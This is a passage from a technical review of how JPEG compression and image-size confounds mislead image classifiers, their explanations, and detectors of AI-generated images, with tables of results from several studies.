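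Prototypes have a similar problem. ProtoPNet displays the patch with the highest score. If compression adds about the same amount of evidence to every patch, which patch scores highest depends on the bird's own features, so the user sees the head even though compression also raised its score.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *This Looks Like Those* that a user shown a single pair of patches may not know whether the network compared colour or shape. Their method, ProtoConcepts, shows several training patches for each prototype, so a user might notice that they are all the same shade of blue. This is less likely to help with a compression confound. If all the photographs of a species come from one website, the extra patches share both their compression and the species' features. The user would need to see an uncompressed patch of that species with a low score, but the training data contain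 none.

### Naming the property behind a match

Another approach is to change one property of an image and measure the effect on the similarity score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* does this for hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. If $g$ is the score for the original image and $\hat g_i$ the score after changing property $i$, the importance of that property is

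$$\phi_i=g-\hat g_i$$

The researchers compare the same patch before and after the change, so a drop cannot come from the prototype matching somewhere else. They adjust the strength of the five changes so that each moves the network's vectors by the same average distance. Otherwise, a property could seem important only because they changed it more. To describe a prototype in general, they average $\phi_i$ over the training images, giving more weight to images that match the prototype well.

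Some results contradicted what a person would assume from the patch. The bird prototype mentioned earlier, which responded more to hue than to shape, seemed to show webbed feet, but its best matches among other species had red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches had dark and light stripes around the eye, whatever the eye's colour.

JPEG compression is not one of the five properties, but according to the paper, users can add other changes. The importance of compression would be the score for the compressed photograph minus the score for the original. Hoffmann and colleagues made essentially this comparison, except that they used each version's highest score and did not hold the patch fixed.

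If the method doesn't vary compression separately, the effect of compression may be mistaken for that of another property. The method changes texture with a filter that removes fine detail but preserves the bird's overall shape, and this filter would probably also weaken the ringing and block edges that compression causes. A network trained on mixed sources that appears to rely on texture could therefore be responding to feathers, compression or both. The method can identify only the properties an investigator chooses to vary, and it is less reliable when one change affects several of them.

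### Tests with planted cues

Explanations are hard to check on an ordinary dataset because nobody knows in advance which cues a network uses. Several research groups have therefore planted a cue and tested whether explanations reveal it.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) used photographs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern. They assigned each photograph one of two labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every photograph that had one particular label by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. A network could exceed 50% accuracy only by using the alteration.

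Of the 100 networks the researchers trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks, nearly all the importance in a heat map should have fallen within the region that the researchers might have altered. None of the five heat-map methods achieved this consistently. When that region covered 40% of the image, the best method, SHAP, placed an average of 69% of the importance there, compared with 40% for a random map. Results also depended on the type of alteration, and the methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence.

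Checking how much of a heat map's importance falls inside the altered region is a useful test only when the alteration covers part of the image. Compression alters the whole image, so every heat map, even a random one, places 100% of its importance in the altered region and passes. The test therefore cannot show that a heat map reflects the classifier's use of compression, and a user cannot tell from the map either.

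Adebayo and colleagues studied the case where a practitioner does not know which cue to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they linked one class in each dataset to a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to images from other classes made the network predict the linked class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained networks for which this happened less than 10% of the time with each cue.

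The heat maps often highlighted the tag, but they did so for both kinds of network. The table shows how closely maps of tagged dog photographs resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag. A value of 1 means the two maps are identical, and Adebayo and colleagues treat values above 0.75 as high.

| Heat-map method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
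| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A person could hardly tell from one of these maps whether the network used the tag. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, where the values were 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that did not.

Blur was harder to detect, and all the heat-map methods had difficulty with it. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It could detect the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, but it had difficulty with blur even then. Of the planted cues, blur is the most like compression, since both remove fine detail. Compression may be even harder to detect, because the blur in this study was confined to the background.

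Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants knew about possible spurious cues and others did not. These were the median ratings for the classifier that relied on a planted cue:

| Explanation shown | Participants not told about possible cues | Participants told about them |
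|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made participants somewhat more doubtful of the classifier, but only those who knew what to look for and used TCAV rejected it. Since about half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the result.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some of these methods, including for cues the user does not know in advance. It proposes a score to compare how well different types of explanation detect spurious correlations. The two conclusions may be compatible, because an explanation can contain a measurable sign of a shortcut that people fail to recognise. In practice, developers often have only one network and no clean version to compare it with.

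### Heat maps that follow the picture instead of the network

The false alarms in these tests may mean that heat maps mostly highlight whatever is conspicuous in a picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the first, on half of each class in the second, and on none in the third.

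The researchers measured performance by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Networks trained with the unequal watermarks had clearly learned the shortcut, since they scored 0.92 on images with the same pattern but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

The heat maps barely reflected whether the watermark had predicted the class during training. With all five methods, watermarked areas received about twice the average importance in either case. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether watermarks had predicted the class during training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained network, produced similar maps.

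A second experiment used an alteration more like compression, because it changed whole images. Clark and colleagues darkened half of a set of animal photographs and lightened half of a set of vehicle photographs. The networks again learned the shortcut, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. For four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel depended mainly on how light the test image was, and hardly on what the network had learned. Deconvolution was the exception. It gave the channel more importance for altered images only in networks trained with the shortcut.

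Some of the highlighting may still be faithful. A network can respond to a watermark without treating it as evidence for a class, for example by learning to discount it or by failing to recognise what it covers. Networks that had never seen watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked images, so the watermarks evidently affected them. But such effects would not explain why a filter that uses no network gives such similar maps.

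Clark and colleagues argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the discovery that a classifier relied on a copyright tag in horse photographs. The original researchers also confirmed that finding by editing the images, so it does not depend on the heat map alone.

If heat maps mainly follow conspicuous features, they should highlight tags even when the classifier doesn't use them, and miss compression, which is rarely conspicuous, even when it does. In the second experiment, the researchers could measure lightness's share of the importance because lightness was one of the networks' three input channels. The same method would not work for compression, because no channel of an image contains only its compression.

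### Boxes drawn in the wrong place

Prototype explanations can also show the wrong location. ProtoPNet draws its box around the highest 5% of values in the enlarged map of similarity scores. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this procedure ignores which pixels each score depends on. In most prototype networks, every score can depend on the entire image. In the most restricted case they report, a network built on VGG-19, each score can still depend on about 70% of the image. A score shown as a box around a bird's head may therefore also reflect compression traces in the sky. Their alternative, PixPNet, limits how much of the image each score can depend on and draws boxes to match.

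A similarity score can depend on some pixels more than others. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured how much pixels mattered by blackening them and recording how far the score fell. They compared several ways of choosing the pixels, including the standard procedure and PRP, which traces a score back through the network's layers. In a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50, blackening the pixels chosen by PRP, less than 2% of a prototype's source image, typically removed about 80% of the score. This shows that a few pixels were necessary for a close match, but the remaining pixels, or a property shared by all of them, may also have influenced the score.

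The standard procedure did especially badly with ProtoTree, the prototype network built as a decision tree. When Xu-Darme and colleagues blackened up to 2% of the pixels the procedure had marked in prototype images, the score stayed at 98% of its original value on average, compared with 99% for randomly chosen pixels and 78% for those chosen by PRP.

Poorly placed boxes can suggest shortcuts that don't exist. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird:

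| Network | Patches shown | Standard procedure | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Test images | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Prototypes | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Test images | 8.8% | 8.0% |

The standard boxes made ProtoTree seem to compare tree branches in many photographs when it was also using the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues call this a false sense of bias. The error was smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because they had cropped its images to the bird, leaving less background for a box to fall on.

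Better boxes would correct this mistake but would not reveal a compression shortcut, since a patch can lie entirely on the bird and still match because of compression. Xu-Darme and colleagues make the general point that a network that focuses on the object may still base its decision on information that people would not understand.

### What a plausible explanation supports

When images come from mixed sources, a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the classifier uses the object and almost no evidence that it ignores compression. A network that uses both can produce much the same explanation as one that uses only the object. Suppose 95% of networks without a compression shortcut give plausible explanations, as do 90% of networks with one. If a researcher initially thinks a shortcut is as likely as not, a plausible explanation lowers its probability only from 50% to about 49%.

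An implausible explanation deserves attention but does not prove that the network uses a shortcut. A box on a branch may be a drawing error, and a heat map may highlight a tag that the network ignores. The researcher can edit the image to check whether the network relies on the branch or the tag.

To find out whether compression affects a classifier's answer, the researcher has to change the compression while keeping the picture the same, and then compare the predictions. For a prototype network, she should also compare the similarity scores at a fixed patch to see how far compression affects the displayed matches.

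A researcher who wants to use explanations to look for shortcuts should first test whether explanations can reveal a reliance on compression. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on a network that is certain to use a known cue. For compression, the researcher could take images from a single source, compress those in half of the classes, train one network on the resulting dataset and another on the unaltered images, and confirm by recompression that only the first has learned the shortcut. Colleagues who do not know which network is which could then try to identify the first from the explanations. If they do no better than chance, the absence of any sign of compression in the explanations for the researcher's real network is not evidence that it ignores compression.

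## Detectors of generated images trained on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes

Researchers accidentally introduced a compression confound, like the deliberate one in the bird experiment, into datasets used to train *detectors*, classifiers that tell AI-generated images from real photographs. They usually took the photographs from existing web collections, whose files were JPEGs. They generated the fakes themselves and saved them as PNGs, which lose no detail. A detector could score well just by recognising JPEG compression.

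A detector also needs fine traces more than a bird classifier does. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) point out in *BIAS-ID* that generated images often look as convincing as photographs, so a detector has to rely on faint marks that a camera or generator leaves in the pixels. JPEG compression alters those marks and adds its own.

In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) trace this problem back to at least 2013, when forensic researchers noticed that the forged and untouched images in a dataset for detecting tampered photographs had different JPEG quality factors.

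### Six datasets with the same difference

In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) compared the file formats and image sizes in six common datasets. The table lists the last three datasets by the first author of the paper that introduced each.

| Dataset | Real images | Size of real images | Generated images | Size of generated images, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | JPEG | Varied | PNG | 128×128 to 1024×1024 |
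| ForenSynths | Mostly former JPEGs, saved as PNG | Resized to 256×256 | PNG | 256×256 |
| DIRE | JPEG | Varied | PNG | 256×256 to 1024×1024 |
| Epstein | JPEG | Varied | PNG | 256×256 to 1024×1024 |
| Ricker | JPEG | Resized to 256×256 | PNG | 256×256 |
| Ojha | JPEG | Varied | PNG | 256×256 |

All six datasets have a compression confound, and only ForenSynths and Ricker have real and generated images of the same size. In ForenSynths, the photographs were saved as PNGs after JPEG compression, so the file format does not reveal the confound.

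Grommelt and colleagues experimented on GenImage, which contains about 1.3 million real and 1.3 million generated images. The real images come from ImageNet, where most files have a quality factor of 96. The fakes come from eight generators. Seven, including Midjourney and two versions of Stable Diffusion, are *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The eighth, BigGAN, is a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), which is trained against a classifier that is itself trained to recognise the network's output.

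GenImage has eight subsets, one per generator, each with roughly equal numbers of real and generated images. Researchers normally train a detector on one subset and test it on all eight, to see whether it can detect fakes from generators it was not trained on. When Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet50 detectors this way, each was nearly perfect on its own generator but did poorly on many of the others.

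### Compressing the fakes, then the photographs

The researchers first compressed the test images and gave them to these detectors. Accuracy fell sharply, even at quality 95. It averaged 53.91% over all combinations of training and test generators, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors still classified nearly all the photographs correctly, so they must have recognised only about 8% of the compressed fakes.

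The detectors might have produced this result because they had learned that compressed images are real, or because compression had erased the generators' traces. To distinguish these explanations, Grommelt and colleagues repeated the test on real photographs, which have no generator traces to lose. They used 1024×1024 photographs of faces from FFHQ, a collection stored as PNG, and a detector trained on the Midjourney subset. The table shows how many of the photographs the detector correctly classified as real.

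| Version of the photographs | Classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 99.99% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

Compression removed three quarters of the false alarms at quality 95 and all of them at quality 60. Image size was the same in every version, so it cannot explain the improvement. The simplest explanation is that the detector used compression as a sign of a real photograph. It might instead have been responding to some fine pattern in the photographs that resembled a generator trace and that compression removed.

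### Were the FFHQ photographs really uncompressed?

Grommelt and colleagues describe the FFHQ files as uncompressed, but this is probably true only of their storage format. FFHQ stands for Flickr-Faces-HQ, and photographs on Flickr are normally JPEGs. FFHQ's makers also aligned the faces, which usually involves rotating and resizing the images. This would have weakened the traces of the earlier JPEG compression but not necessarily removed them.

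If the photographs were once JPEGs, faint traces of that compression may have helped the detector reach 80.45% accuracy, and its accuracy on photographs that have never been compressed could be lower. The rows of the table would still be comparable, because they all use the same photographs with the same earlier compression. Adding fresh compression made the detector more likely to classify the photographs as real.

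Synthbuster, a collection of supposedly uncompressed fakes, contains a similar mistake. Its PNG images from Adobe's Firefly generator had previously been saved as JPEGs, so Ricker and colleagues left them out.

Ricker and colleagues' own experiment avoids the doubt about FFHQ because it started from RAISE-1k, a collection of 1,000 raw photographs. Guillaro and colleagues had already resized these and generated matching fakes with FLUX, a diffusion model. Ricker's team trained three detectors on 800 images of each kind and tested them on another 200 of each, compressed at JPEG quality levels from 100 down to 10. Each detector scored images from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). The table shows the average change in score after compression.

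| Training images | Change for photographs | Change for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs at quality 80, fakes uncompressed | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Photographs uncompressed, fakes at quality 80 | +0.624 | +0.252 |
| Both compressed at random quality levels | +0.077 | −0.030 |

Compression moved the scores towards whichever class had been compressed in training. In the first row, the photographs' scores fell by an average of 0.489. Their average score before compression must have been at least that high, so the detector must have rated many of them as likely fakes.

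Ricker and colleagues found a similar shift in AIDE, a published detector trained on ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, the combination used in one of GenImage's subsets. Its scores for both the RAISE photographs and the fakes fell as compression increased. The researchers suggest that this may be because AIDE uses frequency information, which JPEG changes. They did not control AIDE's training data, as they did for their own three detectors, so the shift alone does not prove that the file formats caused it.

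### Image size as a second shortcut

GenImage's classes differ in image size as well as compression. The photographs vary in size, with many around 450×450 pixels, whereas each generator produces images of a fixed size. ResNet50 shrinks every image to 224×224. GLIDE's fakes, at 256×256, hardly change, but most photographs lose much more detail and some are squashed into a square. The detector can use the effects of this resizing to tell the classes apart.

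To test for this, Grommelt and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs of different sizes. They used detectors trained with matched compression, because the original detectors recognised JPEG photographs of every size almost perfectly. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128×128 images made most of its errors on photographs with one side between 100 and 150 pixels. The detector trained on Midjourney's 1024×1024 images did worse on large photographs.

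The Stable Diffusion detectors showed no clear trend. The Stable Diffusion fakes were 512×512 pixels, close to the size of most photographs, so size was less useful for telling the classes apart. Some size ranges contained few photographs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single value.

### Retraining on matched images

Grommelt and colleagues then removed the two shortcuts in turn. They first trained detectors only on photographs with a quality factor of 96 and on fakes compressed at the same setting. The new detectors coped better with compressed test images. These are the average accuracies over all combinations of generators:

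| Quality factor of test images | Original training images | Training images all at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

Accuracy still fell as compression became stronger, but the loss of generator traces could explain this. Some detectors were much less affected. The BigGAN detector, which had originally classified every fake at quality 95 as real, now performed nearly as well at quality 60 as on less compressed images.

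To match size as well, the researchers selected photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side and combined them with fakes from the three generators that produce 512×512 images. They used equal numbers of real and generated images from each ImageNet class, and cropped all images to 450×450 before shrinking them. This reduced the training data for each detector from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

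Average accuracy across GenImage's generators nevertheless rose for both network designs, ResNet50 and a transformer called Swin-T:

| Training generator | ResNet50, original | ResNet50, matched | Swin-T, original | Swin-T, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.16% | 83.90% | 74.14% | 85.90% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.27% | 83.39% | 74.93% | 86.80% |
| Wukong | 71.61% | 80.93% | 73.20% | 84.80% |
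| Average | 71.68% | 82.74% | 74.09% | 85.83% |

ResNet50's largest gain on any pair of generators was 41.29 percentage points. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on Wukong images. Both generators produce 512×512 images, so the original detectors had probably benefited from the size shortcut there.

The test files also differed. Grommelt and colleagues compressed the PNG test images at quality 96 for the retrained detectors. The original detectors' results appear to come from the unaltered files, in which a lack of compression still indicated a fake. If so, the original detectors did worse than the retrained ones even though they could still use the shortcut.

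ResNet50 gained 11 points after the researchers changed compression, image size, cropping and the balance of ImageNet classes, so the gain does not measure the effect of compression alone. Matching only compression slightly improved recognition of images from other generators.

### Why matching compression did not hurt

Grommelt and colleagues had not expected even that slight improvement. All eight subsets pair JPEG photographs with PNG fakes, so a detector that relied on compression should have worked on all of them, and removing the shortcut should have lowered its accuracy. The gain from matching size is easier to explain. Fakes from different generators differ in size, so a rule learned from 512×512 images can fail on images of 128×128 or 1024×1024 pixels.

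They offer two explanations for the effect of matching compression. Without the shortcut, a detector has to learn the generator's traces, which may survive resizing and other changes better than the cues it used before. Alternatively, the original detectors may have learned to distinguish real JPEG artefacts from the imitations produced by diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs. These imitations may differ from one generator to another.

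The researchers tested neither explanation, but their other results show that the original detectors did not rely only on JPEG compression. A detector that did would have been nearly perfect on every subset, and would have classified most of the FFHQ PNGs as fake unless enough traces of their earlier JPEG compression had survived. The actual detectors did poorly on many generators, and the Midjourney detector classified four fifths of the FFHQ PNGs as real.

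All these results would fit a detector that classifies an image as fake only if it both lacks compression and contains familiar generator traces. Such a detector would classify compressed fakes as real, along with uncompressed fakes from unfamiliar generators. Matched training removes the first condition, so the detector relies on generator traces, as in the first explanation. The second explanation could be tested with a generator trained only on images that had never been compressed, because its fakes should contain no imitation of JPEG artefacts.

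### How results change with the real photographs

A detector that treats compression as a sign of a real photograph should perform differently depending on which photographs the test includes. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) compares results on different sets of real photographs while evaluating its own detector, ZED. ZED learns only from real images. It predicts each pixel's value from the surrounding pixels, calculates how much data it would take to store the image without loss, and compares this with the expected amount. A large discrepancy suggests a fake.

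They tested ZED and ten earlier detectors on fakes paired with photographs from six collections. The table gives the AUC (another name for AUROC) of three detectors. DIRE, which shares its name with the dataset, uses the difference between an image and a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. NPR looks for traces left by the enlargement steps inside generators.

| Photographs | Format according to Cozzolino and colleagues | DIRE | NPR | ZED |
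|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | JPEG | 0.997 | 0.915 | 0.922 |
| ImageNet | JPEG | 0.997 | 0.815 | 0.859 |
| LAION | JPEG | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.919 |
| LSUN | JPEG | 0.534 | 0.980 | 0.890 |
| FFHQ | Uncompressed | 0.397 | 0.818 | 0.894 |
| RAISE | Uncompressed | 0.455 | 0.530 | 0.893 |

DIRE was almost perfect on three of the JPEG collections but no better than guessing on RAISE. Even when all the fakes came from one generator, SDXL (a version of Stable Diffusion), DIRE's AUC was 0.995 with photographs from COCO and 0.471 with those from RAISE.

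This pattern suggests a compression shortcut but does not establish one, because the collections also differ in content, image size and other processing. DIRE's result on LSUN shows that the photographs' format cannot be the whole explanation, because LSUN's photographs are also JPEGs. The FFHQ images were probably once compressed as JPEGs too.

Cozzolino and colleagues argue that compression differences do not affect ZED, since its AUC was similar for both groups of photographs. The RAISE result supports this, but they do not report the effect of recompressing the same photographs. They also warn that ZED may fail on strongly compressed or resized images, which are common on the web.

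### When compression seems to improve detection

In tests with a compression confound, compression can appear to make fakes easier to recognise, although it should make them harder to recognise. In tests by Ricker and colleagues with RAISE photographs and matching fakes, AIDE's average accuracy and AUC improved under compression, even though its scores for both classes moved towards "real". Reporting only accuracy would have made AIDE look robust.

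In a June 2026 audit, *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang investigated a similar case using 800 photographs and 700 fakes from GenImage. One of their methods passed each image through Stable Diffusion's *autoencoder*, a network that condenses an image and rebuilds it, and measured how much the image changed. Fakes usually change less.

When the change was measured with the AlexNet network, AUC rose from 0.740 for the original files to 0.762 when all images were compressed at quality 50. Zhou and Wang attribute the improvement to the file formats. The photographs were already JPEG-compressed, so compressing them again initially altered them less than it altered the fakes.

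They then re-encoded every image at quality 95 before applying the stronger compression. The rise in AUC shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN, whose AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.979, perhaps because compression interacts unusually with its small, enlarged images. The initial re-encoding also could not undo the photographs' earlier compression, so the two classes still had different compression histories.

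Changes as small as 0.022 are hard to interpret with 1,500 images, and Zhou and Wang give no confidence intervals. Other choices in the experiment mattered more. Replacing AlexNet with VGG-16 raised AUC on the original files from 0.740 to 0.825. With VGG-16, compression lowered performance both before and after re-encoding. Keeping images at their original size also reversed the trend for AlexNet.

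Re-encoding changed AUC by at most 0.010 when images were not compressed further. In this audit, the format difference therefore hardly affected the main results, but it did distort the measured effect of compression on performance.

### One quantisation table per class

Saving both classes as JPEGs does not remove the confound if the settings differ. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) report such a case from September 2026. They combined three published detectors into one system and tested it on 1,000 FFHQ photographs and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, a generator trained on FFHQ. All 2,000 files were 1024×1024 JPEGs. The best individual detector, a version of AIDE trained on fakes from another GAN, ProGAN, had an AUC of 0.9961.

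After a reviewer's question, they examined the headers of the first 250 images in each class. All the photographs shared one set of quantisation tables and all the fakes shared another:

| | Photographs | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the quantisation steps | 1,483 | 375 |
| Median bytes per pixel | 0.2399 | 0.4253 |

These sums exactly match those that libjpeg's rule gives for its standard brightness and colour tables combined at quality 92 and quality 98. Both settings compress the image only mildly, and the difference would be hard to see, but a program could separate the sampled images perfectly without reading their pixels.

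The detectors did not read the headers, and AIDE had not been trained on these images, so the confound could have raised AIDE's AUC only if AIDE already associated stronger compression with real photographs. It may well have, because ProGAN also supplied the training fakes for ForenSynths, where most of the photographs had previously been saved as JPEGs. The AIDE version that Ricker and colleagues tested also tended to associate stronger compression with real photographs, though it had different training data.

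Singh and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the 0.9961 comes from traces of generation and how much from compression. The figure is therefore no evidence that AIDE can recognise StyleGAN faces once real and generated images have the same compression. Their combined system reached 0.9985 after they refitted it on the same faces. This result is no easier to interpret, because refitting could favour any detector whose scores followed compression.

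The same problem affects Singh and colleagues' second test, on 80 screenshots, where the ProGAN version of AIDE had an AUC of 0.4563 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.59). The detector may have failed because the screenshots showed different content from the faces, or because they no longer offered a useful compression cue. Re-encoding all the faces at one setting and scoring them again would help decide between these explanations. Singh and colleagues say this experiment would need few resources, but they had not run it.

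### Training on aligned pairs

Photographs and generated images still differ in other ways when their file settings match. Grommelt and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, whereas GenImage's photographs come from ImageNet, so a detector could learn to tell the two collections apart by style. Some generators also add an invisible fingerprint to their images. More recently, researchers have tried to remove many differences at once by making each fake from a particular photograph.

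Guillaro and colleagues built their detector, B-Free, on this principle. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 regenerate 51,517 photographs from COCO with the same content. To do this, they ran its inpainting function, which normally replaces a selected part of a picture, with nothing selected. They also made versions in which the program replaced an object, and restored the original background in some of these. In total, they produced 309,102 fakes.

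To measure what each step contributed, they trained the same network on different sets of fakes. The test images came from seven generators and three social media platforms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on generated images, with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Fakes used for training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from text descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% |
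| Photographs rebuilt by an autoencoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Photographs regenerated by Stable Diffusion | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Regenerated photographs and versions with replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| As above, with more varied objects and stronger augmentation | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Aligning the content raised balanced accuracy by about 19 points but barely changed AUC. The detector trained on text-based fakes already ranked most fakes above most photographs within each test set, but its scores often fell on the wrong side of the threshold. Alignment mainly corrected these threshold errors. The replaced objects improved both measures.

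The training data also helped an existing detector, RINE. On the same test images, its balanced accuracy was 65.0% when trained on ProGAN fakes and 83.2% when trained on the new dataset. On a version of GenImage with fakes compressed at about the same quality as the photographs, B-Free reached 89.3%, compared with 79.0% for the next best detector.

None of these figures isolates the benefit of matching compression. Guillaro and colleagues used random blurring and JPEG compression in every row of the table, so the gains came from changes in the fakes' content and in how they were made. Their check against format shortcuts was also weaker than they thought. They relied on Synthbuster because they believed all its images were uncompressed, but the Firefly images they included had previously been JPEGs.

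A regenerated picture may still lack the exact compression traces of the photograph it came from. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) describes a method called DDA, whose developers found that matching pixels was not enough, so they matched the images' frequencies too. The paper also warns that detectors can still learn unknown shortcuts from such data.

Ricker and colleagues found that B-Free's scores were stable under mild and moderate JPEG compression of the RAISE photographs and their matching fakes. The scores were less stable on a second collection, especially for fakes. Each of the six detectors in the study was affected by at least one kind of processing.

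A detector trained on aligned fakes can also become dependent on the program that made them. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on future generators that work very differently from Stable Diffusion. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about training on reconstructions from a single source, and combines several kinds of aligned fakes instead.

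*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tries to control for compression by using only JPEGs that the researchers saved with the same software and identical quantisation tables. This prevents the kind of header differences that Singh and colleagues found, but photographs that were already JPEGs can still carry traces of their earlier compression.

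## Resolution, hospital and scanner as marks of the source

Compression and image size predicted the class in the generated-image datasets, and ordinary photo collections can also differ in both. A researcher can test whether a collection's images share any recognisable mark by training a network to classify images by collection instead of by object.

Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". According to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026), Torralba and Efros took images from 12 widely used collections, described them with hand-designed measurements, and trained a simple classifier to identify each image's collection. The classifier did much better than chance, though it should have performed poorly if all the collections had been unbiased samples of the visual world. Torralba and Efros attributed the result to differences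 in scene content, photographic style and framing.

### The test on web images

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three collections they expected to be hard to tell apart. YFCC comes from Flickr, CC contains captioned images from around the internet, and DataComp draws on Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. They trained a ConvNeXt network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. The network classified 84.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

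Twenty machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. A ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50, reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three "collections" at random from YFCC alone. Networks could memorise small training sets of this kind, but their accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%. The 84.7% must therefore reflect real differences between the collections.

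JPEG compression was an obvious possible explanation, because the collections may have different typical quality factors. To test this and other low-level explanations, Liu and He applied one type of corruption at a time to all the training and test images and trained a new network for each.

| Damage to all images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Random colour changes, stronger setting | 80.2% |
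| Added noise, stronger setting | 75.1% |
| Blur, stronger setting | 78.1% |
| Reduction to 64×64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduction to 32×32 pixels | 68.4% |

They conclude that low-level marks are not the main cause. This is reasonable for the finest JPEG marks, since reducing a 500-pixel photograph to 64×64 pixels removes the block grid.

The experiment is less conclusive about low-level marks in general. Each network was given images damaged in only one way, so it could still use colour when fine detail was removed, or fine detail when colours were altered. Coarse compression errors, such as small steps in brightness, can also survive blurring and shrinking.

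Liu and He also found direct evidence that the networks learned something about content. They froze a network trained to name the three collections and trained a linear classifier on its output to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classifier was right for 27.7% of the images, compared with 6.7% when the network had random weights and 76.7% when it was an encoder trained by an ordinary self-supervised method. Learning to name collections therefore taught the network some useful visual features, but far fewer than it would have learned from training designed to teach them.

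### Original size as a clue

Saleknia and Sabokrou suspect that an image's original size marks its source, and this damage may not have removed that mark. As in the generated-image datasets, resizing leaves traces of the original size. A thumbnail 100 pixels wide looks soft when enlarged to 224 pixels, whereas a 640-pixel photograph shrunk to the same size looks crisp. Resizing also involves calculating new pixel values from the old ones, called *interpolation*, and the slight errors this introduces depend on how much the size changes.

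The collections differ in image size. DataComp is the dominant source of images whose height and width average about 100 pixels, while CC is the most common source at about 640 pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs to classify images by collection, starting from ImageNet weights and using 10,000 images per collection, and obtained accuracies between 84.21% and 86.53%. Most of the misclassified images had sizes that were common in more than one collection.

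Their other evidence comes from abstract textures with no recognisable content. They generated 1,000 at each of two sizes and gave them to the trained networks.

| Network | 100-pixel textures assigned to DataComp | 640-pixel textures assigned to CC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 80.8% | 51.0% |
| MViTv2 | 74.6% | 49.3% |
| EfficientViT | 83.1% | 57.1% |

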